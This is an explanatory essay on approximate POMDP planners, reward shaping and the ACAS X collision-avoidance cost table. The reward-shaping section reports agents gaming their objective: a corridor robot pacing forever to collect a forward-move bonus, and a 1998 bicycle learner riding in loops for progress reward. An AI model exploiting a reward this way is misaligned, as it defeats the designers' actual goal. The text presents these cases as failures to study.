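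For any fixed ρ and any finite horizon, the algorithm finds a policy within a chosen error ε of the optimum in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. A solver can also calculate the best ρ for a given problem in polynomial time. But the running time has 1/ρ in its exponent, and blind guessing among n states achieves ρ = 1/n, so the guarantee is useful only if the observations give a ρ much larger than 1/n.

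### Whether there is a best plan

The complexity results concern how hard it is to find an optimal policy. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that a machine acting in the open world, such as a planetary rover, usually has no optimal plan to find, because rovers and people make local plans, each for a few goals, and such plans can always be extended.

Pollock's example is an office robot that must deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. Suppose that delivering to office 1 is worth 8, delivering to office 2 is worth 7, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Delivering to office 1 is worth more than delivering to office 2, but less than delivering to office 2 and then recharging, which is worth 12. Delivering to office 1 and then recharging is worth 13, and adding some further errand will make a plan worth even more. If a plan is acceptable only when no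 competing plan has a higher expected value, the robot may never accept any plan.

Forbidding plans that combine unrelated errands doesn't help. Pollock describes a one-ton truck that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once may damage the springs, so two trips may be best, but that plan combines two unrelated deliveries.

A full POMDP policy avoids the problem because it already gives an action for every belief. Nothing can be added to it, so all policies have the same scope and their expected values are comparable. Kaelbling and colleagues describe such policies as "universal plans over belief space". This answers Pollock's logical objection, but only for the states, actions and horizon that the designer has chosen. Pollock points out that the best policy for an enlarged problem may not contain the best policy for the original one. In the tiger problem, for example,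 the best lead is three when the game ends with the first door and two when more games follow. A policy is therefore optimal only for the problem as written, and the designer influences the program's behaviour by deciding what to leave out.

Pollock also answers that nobody could compute a universal plan for the whole world. A machine that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock cites an estimate that the universe contains only 10⁷⁸ elementary particles.

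Even a simple task can have this many states. In one of Pollock's puzzles, 300 blocks sit on a table, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Each removed block earns $100, and each push costs $2. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only 10% of the time. The player gets 300 pushes and may pay $1 between pushes to look at the table. Pollock reports that people quickly find the best plan, which is to push every button once and never look. The first push on a block is worth $53 on average, while another push on a block that has already failed to move is worth $8. Yet the puzzle has 2⁶⁰⁰ states as a POMDP, and none of the decision-theoretic planners that Pollock surveyed could solve it.

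The puzzle is a stronger argument against listing every state than against comparing expected values, since the $53 and the $8 are expected values. Pollock's proposal still uses them. The machine merges all its adopted plans into one master plan and accepts any change that raises the master plan's expected value. The office robot would add the delivery to office 1 and the recharge, and leave out a second delivery that takes effort and achieves nothing. It would keep looking for improvements and, whenever it had to act, use the best master plan it had found so far.

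## What approximate planners compute instead

Planners for larger problems also act on the best plan found so far, and most of them simplify the calculation. An exact backup averages over all states and observations, picks the best action at every belief, and repeats this for every remaining step. Each common shortcut drops or alters one of these operations. The planner still compares one number per action, but that number is no longer the expected utility of taking the action and then acting optimally. In the version of the tiger problem that ends when a door opens, the correct value at the start is 3.77, and the value each shortcut produces can be compared with it.

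### Treating the state as visible from the next step

QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995), first solves the much easier problem in which the program can see the state. This gives a value Q(s, a) for every state and action, and QMDP averages these values over the belief:

Q_MDP(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

The average takes account of uncertainty about the current state, but it treats all uncertainty as gone after the next step.

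A program that could see the tiger would open the safe door at once and get 10, so QMDP scores listening at −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 at every belief. Its scores for opening a door match the exact calculation, at 6.68 when one side leads by two sounds and 9.40 when it leads by three. QMDP therefore listens until the lead is three and then opens a door, which is the optimal policy. But it reports a value of 8.5 at the start instead of 3.77, because its calculation includes one round of listening and the policy needs 4.2 on average.

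The right behaviour here is partly luck, because listening is the only way to delay opening a door. Suppose the program can also wait, which has no penalty but gives no information about the tiger. Waiting scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which beats listening. It also leaves the belief unchanged, so the program waits forever, computing a value of 9.5 at every step but earning 0. Even when its belief puts the tiger behind one door with probability 99.5%, the program waits, because opening the other door scores only 9.40.

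A common fix is to search exactly for a few steps and use QMDP only for the leaf estimate. Tan and Xu (2026) prove in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* that QMDP's bias then shrinks geometrically with the number of exact steps. They also show that QMDP makes no error on the part of the value that is linear in the belief, so it does well where information hardly matters. In the original tiger problem, one exact step lowers the reported value from 8.5 to about 7.1, and three steps lower it to about 4.9. With the free waiting action, each exact step lowers the score for waiting by only 5%, and the program doesn't listen until the search covers 18 steps.

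### Cutting the horizon

With a discount factor of 0.95, a planner that stops after step 20 and counts the rest as zero ignores 36% of the total weight. How much this matters depends on the problem. In the tiger problem, a planner that looks one step ahead compares only immediate rewards, so it listens until opening a door has a higher expected reward than the −1 for listening. This happens at a lead of two, and the resulting policy earns 3.30. Looking three steps ahead is enough to find the optimal policy, although the planner's estimate of the value at the start is then only about 2.3.

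A bad leaf estimate can make a short horizon much more harmful. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a person crossing a narrow bridge in the dark, with positions numbered from 0 to 9. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except the last step off the far end, which has none. Calling for rescue ends the attempt with a penalty of 20 plus the current position. Walking across is best, with a total discounted penalty of 7.40. Suppose a planner starts at position 0, looks five steps ahead and assumes the person will call for rescue at the end of its search. Walking five steps and then calling has a discounted penalty of about 23.9, so the planner prefers to call at once for a penalty of 20. The planner prefers walking only if its search reaches the tenth step.

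Some planners use a trained value network as the leaf estimate, which brings in the network's errors. Others simulate a simple default policy up to a distant cut-off. For the two planners described next, the cut-off is usually about 90 steps, where the discount has fallen to 0.01. Rewards after the cut-off can add at most a fifth of the largest one-step reward. But the planner optimises far fewer steps. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that online planners tend to do poorly when they have to look more than about 15 steps ahead.

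### Averaging simulated futures

One test problem for planners is a version of Pac-Man in which the player can't see where the ghosts are. It has about 10⁵⁶ states, far too many to average over. POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010), replaces the averages with simulations. It needs no written-out probabilities, only a simulator like the function G in POMDPs.jl. Each simulation goes as follows:

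1. Draw a state from the current belief, which the program stores as a collection of sample states, or particles.
2. Move down a tree of histories. At history h, take the action a with the highest V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)), where V is the average return so far and N counts visits. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a history outside the tree, add it to the tree and continue with a simple default policy, such as random moves.
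4. Add up the discounted rewards and update the averages along the path.

When time runs out, the program takes the action with the highest average. It then follows the branch of the tree that matches the real observation, and the particles stored there become the new belief.

The average stored at a history includes results from every action the search has tried there, even bad ones. Suppose it has tried a door worth 10 on 95 occasions and a door worth −100 on five. The stored value is 4.5, although a program at that point would choose the first door and get 10. This error shrinks as the search concentrates on the better action. Silver and Veness prove that the values converge to the optimal ones if the belief is correct, the horizon is finite and c is suitable.

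Convergence can be extremely slow. When Ye and colleagues gave POMCP one second per move on the bridge, it scored −20. Simulations that ended in an early rescue kept scoring better than those that first went some way along the bridge. Ye and colleagues also cite a proof that, in the worst case, the running time of POMCP's search rule is a tower of exponentials.

Averages of simulations are noisy even when the search is working well. Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so halving it takes four times as many. At a lead of two in the tiger problem, opening a door gives 10 in 97% of simulations and −100 in the other 3%. The average of 500 simulations has a standard error of about 0.84, which is larger than the true difference of 0.54 between listening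 and opening. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 35,000 simulations. POMCP can run hundreds of thousands per second on simple problems, but a detailed robot simulator may be far slower.

The particles also cause errors. Many planners weight each particle by how well it fits the latest observation. If one particle out of 1,000 gets 90% of the weight, the collection is only about as useful as 1.2 equally weighted samples. Lee and colleagues explain that lopsided weights are common when the state has many variables. Their search-and-rescue robot therefore uses particles only for its own position and calculates the distributions for landmarks and victims with formulas. In their tests, it earned more reward with far fewer particles and simulations.

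### Planning against fixed scenarios

The planner DESPOT draws its random samples before it starts to search. It typically uses 500 scenarios, each with a starting state drawn from the belief and a list of random numbers, one for each future step. The simulator uses these numbers to determine the outcome of every chance event, so within one scenario the same actions always lead to the same states and observations. The search tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in some scenario. In a game of tag where a robot has five actions and about 1.5 million possible laser readings, a full tree has about 4 × 10²⁰ beliefs at the third step, while DESPOT's tree has at most 62,500.

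A policy's score is its average discounted reward over the scenarios. The policy must take the same action in all scenarios that produce the same observations, because the program cannot distinguish them.

For each node of the tree, DESPOT keeps a lower bound, found by simulating a default policy, and an upper bound from an optimistic estimate. It explores the action with the highest upper bound and then the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. It updates both bounds on the way back up the tree, and stops when the gap at the root is small enough or time runs out. On the bridge, this search found the optimal plan even though its default policy was to call for rescue at once. On a large version of Rock Sample, a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, Ye and colleagues measured an average score of 18.64 for DESPOT and 12.23 for POMCP.

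### Rare disasters

A sample of 500 futures has a 61% chance of containing no instance of a one-in-a-thousand disaster, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.61. Suppose a shortcut gains a robot 5 points but has a 0.001 chance of a crash that loses 10,000. The risk of a crash lowers the shortcut's expected utility by 10, so the robot should not take it. But in 61% of searches, the sample contains no crash and the planner rates the shortcut 5 points better. In the other 39%, the sample contains at least one crash, so the planner estimates the expected loss at 20 points or more.

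Increasing the penalty to a million doesn't help in the 61% of searches whose samples contain no crash. Replanning makes a miss more likely, because if the shortcut stays open for three steps and the planner draws new samples at each, there is a 94% chance that at least one search misses the crash. A search needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including a crash. An engineer can instead make the simulator produce crashes more often and give each one less weight in the average. This keeps the average correct, but somebody has to know in advance which events are dangerous.

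### Taking the best of noisy estimates

Suppose a planner has an unbiased estimate of each action's value, meaning that the errors average zero. If it picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high on average. This is because the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value, and the chosen action's true value can't be higher than that. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

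For example, if ten actions are all worth exactly 5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.84, the highest estimate is about 6.3 on average. The curse can also lead the planner to choose a worse option. Suppose one route is worth 5 and its estimate is exact, while another is worth 4 and its estimate has a standard error of 2. The planner picks the worse route 31% of the time, and its estimate for that route is then about 6.3 on average. Picking the highest estimate therefore favors options with noisier estimates.

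Overestimation happens at every level of a search tree, because each backup takes a maximum over estimates that are already too high. POMCP partly avoids this by averaging inside the tree, but it still picks the action with the highest average at the root.

Ye and colleagues give a clear example in which an adventurer can drive through a five-cell ruin to reach a treasure worth at least 101. Every move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, which incurs a penalty of 10 and ends the trip. A sensor reports the treasure's value and is right 70% of the time. The best policy is to stay put, which earns 0. They built 1,000 DESPOT trees, each with 500 scenarios. Staying was the best action in every tree when the treasure had two possible values, but driving off was the best action in about half of the trees when it had 50.

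The 50 possible sensor readings split the scenarios into small groups of about five after the first move. By chance, one or two of these groups contain no wreck on the next move. The planner drives on in those groups and stops in the others, so the trip looks worthwhile on average. Programs that planned this way scored −6.06.

Simulating the chosen policy again with new samples gives an unbiased estimate of its value, but doesn't show which policy would have been better. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior expectation for each option and move each estimate towards it, adjusting the noisiest estimates most.

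### Penalising large policies

DESPOT's remedy is to maximise the sampled average minus a penalty:

V̂(π) − λ|π|

where |π| is the number of decision points in the policy tree and λ is the penalty for each one. A large tree has more opportunities to exploit accidents in the sample. With the penalty, the adventurer stays put and scores 0. In the Pac-Man problem, the penalty raised DESPOT's average score from about 270 to 318.

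The penalty on larger policies comes from a theorem, not from the designer's objective. The theorem gives a lower bound on each policy's true value, and the bound is lower for larger policies. Maximising it would select the policy with the best guaranteed value. But Ye and colleagues chose the penalty's weight, λ, by trying five values on training problems, and zero worked best on four of their seven tests. When λ is tuned this way, the score is neither the expected utility nor a guaranteed minimum.

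The penalty also makes behaviour depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten makes a fixed λ ten times less important. POMCP's constant c has the same problem. Silver and Veness set it from the range of returns in trial runs, so an engineer would have to repeat those runs after changing the rewards.

### Planning with hindsight

Hindsight optimisation makes chance events easier to handle by treating them as known in advance. It samples several futures, finds the best plan for each one separately and averages the values of those plans. Ye and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound on the true value, and that the method and its relatives did well in planning competitions.

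Hindsight optimisation fails when a decision has to come before the chance event. Suppose a robot can bet on a coin toss, winning 10 if right and losing 10 if wrong, or wait one step and bet then. Both options have an expected utility of 0. Hindsight optimisation also gives betting on heads now a score of 0, because the bet is the same in every sampled future. But it gives waiting a score of 9.5, because it makes a separate plan for each future, and each plan contains the winning bet. The robot therefore keeps waiting and never bets.

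A cruder method replaces each action's possible outcomes with the most likely one and replans if something else happens. The penalty for a one-in-a-thousand crash, however large, then has no effect on the plan.

DESPOT can use hindsight optimisation to compute its initial upper bounds. The optimism of these bounds does not harm the final choice if the search has time to finish, because DESPOT uses them only to guide the search and rule out options.

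### Exponential weights

Model-predictive path integral control, or MPPI, is a form of model-predictive control popular for fast vehicles. It makes many random variations of the current plan, simulates them, and gives a variation with total cost S a weight proportional to exp(−S/λ). The next plan is the weighted average of the variations. If λ is small, almost all the weight goes to the variations with the lowest cost.

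The average of several good plans may be a bad plan. If half the good variations pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average goes straight into the tree. A subtler problem arises when the simulations include chance events such as gusts of wind, because a plan can then get a high weight through luck. Over many simulations, the weights favour plans with a low value of

−λ log E[exp(−S/λ)]

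which is never higher than the expected cost. With λ at 10, a plan that costs either 0 or 12 with equal probability scores 4.3. It beats a plan that always costs 5, although its expected cost is 6. At λ = 100, the risky plan scores 5.8 and loses.

Liang and colleagues also use exponential weights, but only over the planner's own choices. Their objective is the reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which proposes sensible actions. The value of a belief is

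V(b) = (1/η) log Σₐ π̄(a | b) exp(η Q(b, a))

where π̄(a | b) is the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and η sets how much reward counts against staying close to it. Inside Q, chance events get an ordinary average, so luck earns no bonus. The formula also replaces the search for the best action with an average over sampled ones, which is much cheaper when there are many actions.

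Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy for their objective may not be the best for the original one. Yet on tasks that need up to 3,000 steps of lookahead, their planner succeeded more often than planners that use the original objective, sometimes several times as often. Nearly maximizing a slightly different objective may give better results than falling far short of the maximum on the original.

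### Concentrating on the worst cases

Some designers change the criterion because they don't want an average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. If α is 0.05, the planner looks only at the worst 5%, and if α is 1, it is back to the ordinary average. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, compare three ways of using it:

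- Static CVaR applies to the total cost of a whole run. This is perhaps the most natural reading of "avoid bad outcomes", but the planner has to track the whole distribution of totals, which is usually impractical.
- Iterated CVaR applies at each step to the values of the beliefs that might come next.
- CVaR of the immediate cost applies at each step to the states that the program might be in now, and averages over the future as usual.

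They favour the third because an existing planner can use it by changing only its cost calculation. In the tiger problem with α at 0.05, opening a door at a lead of three scores −2.0 instead of 9.4, because the score covers only the worst 5% of the belief, which includes the whole chance of meeting the tiger. The program therefore waits for a lead of four. An ordinary planner would wait that long only if the penalty for the tiger's door were above about 452, but the penalty in the reward file is still 100.

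This criterion can also make useless information look valuable. Suppose a robot has to cross a floor that is equally likely to be dry, which gives a cost of 0, or slippery, which gives a cost of 10. With α at 0.5, the crossing has a CVaR of 10. If the robot first finds out whether the floor is slippery, the CVaR is 10 in one case and 0 in the other, or 5 on average. The robot would therefore accept an added cost of almost 5 for information that can't change what it does. The expected cost of the crossing is 5 whether or not the robot finds out first.

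Iterated CVaR is harder to compute reliably. Pariente and Indelman's *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, also from 2026, adapts three planners to it. In tests, the adapted planners had less severe worst cases than the ordinary versions. But the guaranteed accuracy gets worse with every step of lookahead, by a factor of up to 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05.

### What the guarantees cover

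The most informative guarantees come from planners that compute bounds for the specific problem they are solving. SARSOP, an offline solver that Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee published in 2008, stores values as vectors, as an exact solver does, but runs backups only at beliefs that a good policy is likely to reach. Each vector gives the value of a policy that the program could carry out, so the highest vector gives a lower bound on the best achievable value. The solver also keeps an upper bound, which starts from an optimistic estimate such as QMDP's and falls with each backup.

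In the tiger problem, the policy of opening at a lead of two gives a lower bound of 3.30, and three exact backups of QMDP's values give an upper bound of about 4.91. The policy is therefore at most about 1.61 short of the optimum, even if the optimum is unknown. Computing such bounds takes time and memory. In tests by Ye and colleagues, SARSOP handled a Rock Sample problem with 247,808 states but failed on one with about 7.4 million.

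Other guarantees hold for a whole class of problems before the planner runs. Sparse sampling, an algorithm by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, draws N possible next beliefs for every action, evaluates each in the same way and takes the best action at each level. Pariente and Indelman give an explicit bound on its error for H steps of lookahead:

error ≤ Δ · H(H + 1)/2 · √(L / 2N)

where Δ is the range of possible costs for one step, and L is a logarithmic term that grows roughly in proportion to H. With three actions, 20 steps, 500 samples and 95% confidence, L is about 144 and the bound is about 80Δ. The total cost of the run can't vary by more than 21Δ, so the bound adds nothing. Bringing it down to Δ would take about seven million samples for every action at every belief. Even with 500, the tree has more than 10⁶³ nodes, so nobody could run the algorithm that the bound describes.

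DESPOT's bound depends on the size of the policy instead of the number of states. If some small policy is nearly optimal, a moderate number of scenarios is enough to find one about as good. But the bound quickly becomes uninformative as policies grow. In the tiger problem, which has three actions and two observations, suppose DESPOT uses 500 scenarios of 90 steps. The lower bound on a policy's value is then no better than the worst possible score once the policy has ten decision points, and the optimal policy has 15 by its fourth step. DESPOT does well in tests with far fewer scenarios than the theorem requires, so the bound is a poor guide to its actual error. The gap that DESPOT reports when it stops is smaller, but it measures only the distance from the best penalised policy on the sampled scenarios.

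Tan and Xu bound the error of a planner that learns its world model, represents the belief with particles, searches a tree by simulation and uses QMDP at the leaves. The bound has a separate term for each of these sources of error. Setting aside errors in the learned model, deeper search reduces QMDP's bias but spreads the simulations over more branches. With three actions and two observations, 10,000 simulations of one first action leave about 23 for each branch at depth four, and fewer than one at depth six. For a fixed number of simulations, the bound therefore falls at first and then rises as the search gets deeper. The bound also requires the hidden state to keep mixing, so that old errors in the belief fade, and a tiger that stays behind one door doesn't meet this condition.

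Except for the learning terms in Tan and Xu's bound, these guarantees concern value in the world model and under the objective as written. Suppose the model puts listening accuracy at 0.85 when it is actually 0.65. The solver still certifies a value of 3.77 for opening at a lead of three, but the program opens the tiger's door in about 13.5% of episodes and its average score is negative.

### Which planners maximise expected utility

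All these planners contain the written objective and compute with it, as the procedural reading requires. They differ in the quantity they maximise, and the difference is clearest in what they would compute with unlimited time and samples.

| Planner | What it would maximise with unlimited computation | What the user learns about the error |
|---|---|---|
| SARSOP | expected utility | a computed gap, on problems of moderate size |
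| Sparse sampling | expected utility, up to its horizon | a bound, usually too loose to help |
| POMCP | expected utility | only that it shrinks eventually |
| DESPOT | expected utility, if λ falls to zero as scenarios are added | a gap measured on the sampled scenarios |
| QMDP | value if the state became visible after one step | only that the reported value is too high or exact |
| Hindsight optimisation | value if the planner could foresee chance events | only that the reported value is too high or exact |
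| MPPI | an exponentially weighted score | no general bound relative to expected utility |
| CVaR planners with α below 1 | a score based on the worst cases | bounds relative to that score |

The first four planners estimate expected utility, but only SARSOP gives a useful figure for the error, and only on problems it can handle. For larger problems, the evidence comes from comparing planners' scores. On the Rock Sample problem with 247,808 states, DESPOT averaged 21.75 and SARSOP 21.56, a difference within the margin of error. This is good evidence that DESPOT comes close to the optimum there. For Pac-Man, with 10⁵⁶ states, nobody knows the optimal score, so DESPOT's lead over POMCP shows only that it is the better of the two.

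The last four maximise some other function of the written rewards, even when they make no errors. That function may suit a task well. QMDP, for example, picks the right action at every step of the original tiger problem. But an engineer who edits the reward file is changing an input to that function, so the edit may have a larger or smaller effect than the engineer would expect from the numbers.

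Working robots often combine several shortcuts. *POMDP-based object search with growing state space and hybrid action domain* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks for objects in cluttered rooms. The robot plans with particles and tree search, but first a neural network removes actions that look useless. If the network wrongly removes an action, the planner never scores it, whatever reward the objective gives for its results.

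## Objectives adjusted to suit the planner

An engineer who knows how a planner falls short can write an objective that compensates for it. The planner on the dark bridge called for rescue because it looked only five steps ahead. A bonus of 1 for each step forward would have cancelled the penalty for walking and got the person across. The designer's objective is still a crossing with a low total penalty, and it places no value on the steps themselves. The bonus is added to the planner's objective only because of the five-step horizon.

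### Searching for a reward that works

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turn this trick into an optimisation problem. They keep the designer's reward for judging results and let the program plan with a different function, its internal reward. For a given program in a given environment, the best internal reward is

R* = arg max over R of E[ designer's total reward when the program plans with R ]

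The designer's own reward is one of the candidates, so the best candidate does at least as well as that reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the best candidate often does better when the program has limits. They expect no advantage for an unlimited program, since it can maximise the designer's reward.

One experiment simulates a bird on a three-by-three grid, where each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The bird can see the worm, but reaching it may take up to eight steps. A planner with a shorter horizon sometimes finds no reward within reach, scores all moves equally and picks one at random.

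The internal reward adds a second term, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action on that square. This term rewards the bird for actions it hasn't taken lately, so it explores systematically instead of dithering. Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights of the two terms separately for each horizon from 0 to 9. The tuned reward made no difference at a horizon of 0, where the program doesn't plan, or at 8 and above, where it already looks far enough ahead. At the horizons in between it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of lookahead would.

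In another experiment, the planner had no limit on how far ahead it could look, but the bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and the program kept no record of where it had already searched. The bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps when planning with the designer's reward, and one every 167 steps when moving at random. With the tuned reward it ate one every 13 steps, compared with one every 9 for a program that kept a proper belief about the worm's location. The tuned reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to trying neglected actions. Someone who read those weights as a statement of purpose would conclude that the designers cared much more about the bird trying neglected actions than about it eating.

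An internal reward can also steer a program away from places where its world model is wrong. In a third environment, a dark room contained two squares where the bird's location sensor gave the same reading. The bird kept entering and leaving on the same side because the model predicted that it would come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for situations in which the model had predicted badly, and the bird learned to walk around the room. Its average rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, almost the best possible for a bird that avoids the room.

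These rewards can sometimes work well outside the environment they were tuned for. In a world with a strong fan, the reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.078, compared with 0.081 for a reward tuned there and 0.034 for the designer's own reward. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary result.

The method still needs the designer's objective in a form that a computer can score, because the search tests candidate rewards in simulation and scores them by counting worms. The running program doesn't need to contain that objective, only the tuned one. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) run the search while the program is in use, so the planner's objective changes with experience while the designer's stays the same.

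### A bonus that a better planner abuses

An objective that suits one planning horizon may fail badly with another. Suppose a robot at square 0 of a corridor has to make a delivery at square 5. Each move costs 1, the delivery earns 10 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.95. Walking straight there is worth 3.62. A planner that looks two steps ahead counts only the cost of moving, so it stays where it is and earns nothing.

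The engineer therefore adds a bonus of 4 for every move towards square 5. Each such move now scores 4 − 1 = 3, and the two-step planner walks to the end and delivers. Its true reward rises from 0 to 3.62, which is optimal.

Now someone installs a planner that looks three steps ahead. It also walks to square 4, where delivering at once scores 3 + 10 = 13. But it can now consider stepping back, stepping forward again and then delivering:

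−1 + 0.95 × 3 + 0.95² × 13 = 13.58

This is higher, so the robot steps back. It then steps forward, replans and chooses the same detour again. It paces between squares 3 and 4 forever, losing 1 per step, for a true value of −20. An unlimited horizon doesn't help, because under the written objective pacing forever scores about 19 from square 4 and delivering scores 13. The better planner maximises the written objective more accurately, but that objective only worked for a planner that couldn't find the loop.

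In a similar case in 1998, the designers of a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward over and over.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus, and give a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

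F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back takes it away. Over H steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. As H grows, γᴴΦ(s_H) shrinks to nothing, provided that the potentials are bounded. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the program started. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

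Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, the only safe changes are adding a bonus of this form and multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Any other change may make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

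In the corridor, the engineer could set Φ to 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 for squares 0 to 4, and to 0 once the task is over. This is a distance-based potential, one of the kinds that Ng and colleagues suggest. Stepping back from square 4 now scores −1 + 0.95 × 6 − 8 = −3.3, and the detour is no longer worthwhile.

| Planner's objective | Looks 2 steps ahead | Looks 3 or 4 steps ahead | Looks 5 or more steps ahead |
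|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | stays put, 0 | stays put, 0 | delivers, 3.62 |
| Bonus of 4 per forward move | delivers, 3.62 | paces forever, −20 | paces forever, −20 |
| Potential-based bonus | delivers, 3.62 | delivers, 3.62 | delivers, 3.62 |

The same sum explains why the potential helps a short-sighted planner. When a planner stops after H steps, the term γᴴΦ(s_H) doesn't vanish, so the planner maximises its true rewards over H steps plus γᴴΦ(s_H), exactly as if Φ were its leaf estimate. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a similar result for programs that learn by trial and error. A learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with estimates based on Φ.

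A potential-based bonus is therefore safe only for a planner that searches far enough ahead. If a wall blocks the direct route and Φ measures straight-line distance, a planner with a short horizon walks up to the wall and stays there. A longer search fixes this fault, whereas it causes the pacing robot's fault.

### Discounting more than the designer does

Engineers also adjust the discount factor, γ. Lowering it shortens the effective planning horizon, which saves computation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a shorter horizon may, surprisingly, also improve the plans if the planner estimates its world model from data.

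Their explanation is that a long horizon can cause overfitting. With γ at 0, the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, so the estimated transition probabilities don't affect the policy. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on those estimates, so there are more ways for errors in the model to make the planner choose a bad one.

Suppose a robot can take a guaranteed reward of 2 now or try one of ten routes, each of which takes five steps and gives a reward of 10 if it succeeds. The true discount factor is 0.95, and every route succeeds only 10% of the time, so each is worth 0.77. The robot has tried each route five times and uses the success rates as its model. A route that succeeded in two of its five tries appears to succeed 40% of the time and to be worth 3.1. There is a 57% chance that at least one of the ten routes succeeded two or more times, so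 the robot often gives up the guaranteed 2 for a route worth 0.77. It earns about 1.30 on average.

With γ set to 0.8, a route needs at least four successes in five trials to beat the certain reward. This almost never happens, so the robot earns 1.99, measured with the true discount factor. However, if one route really succeeded half the time, it would be worth 3.87, but a planner with γ at 0.8 would score it at 1.64 and reject it, even with a perfect model. The engineer should therefore raise γ again as the data accumulate.

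*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies properties of a problem that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Some of these properties depend only on the reward function. A discount factor γ of 0.8 in a configuration file doesn't show whether the designers cared little about later rewards, wanted faster planning or had only five trials per route.

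### A cost table for aircraft

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Its rules took decades to write. The latest version made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. In 2009, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X. For this system, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory replaced the rules with a world model, a cost function and a solver.

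Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, give the costs for an early research prototype:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| Alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an alert (a faster climb or descent) | 0.009 |
| Reversing an alert (from climb to descend, or the other way) | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

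A near mid-air collision normally means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simplest prototype, which assumed a head-on approach, checked only the vertical distance as the aircraft passed each other. The small negative cost in the last row encourages the system to end an alert once the danger is over. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose the numbers "somewhat arbitrarily", apart from giving alerts a low cost compared with collisions and strengthenings a lower cost than reversals.

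The prototype's state has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they pass each other, and the current advisory, including how long the pilot still needs to respond. A grid over these variables has about 8.7 million points. The solver starts at the moment of passing and works backwards in one-second steps to 40 seconds before. At each point it runs the backup of an exact MDP solver, but minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward. This took less than a minute on one processor core and produced a 263-megabyte table of the expected cost of every available advisory at every point.

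Fifteen seconds into one simulated encounter, the entries were 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for "climb". The system chose the lowest entry and told the pilot to descend. Most of the 0.012 comes from the alert itself.

Some of the resulting behaviour surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes cases in which both aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and the system delays its alert. Waiting until it is clear which aircraft will be higher works better than issuing an advisory that may have to be reversed. In a simplified version, the system also issues no alert in the last five seconds. In the model, pilots take five seconds to react, so an alert that late would be penalised without preventing a collision.

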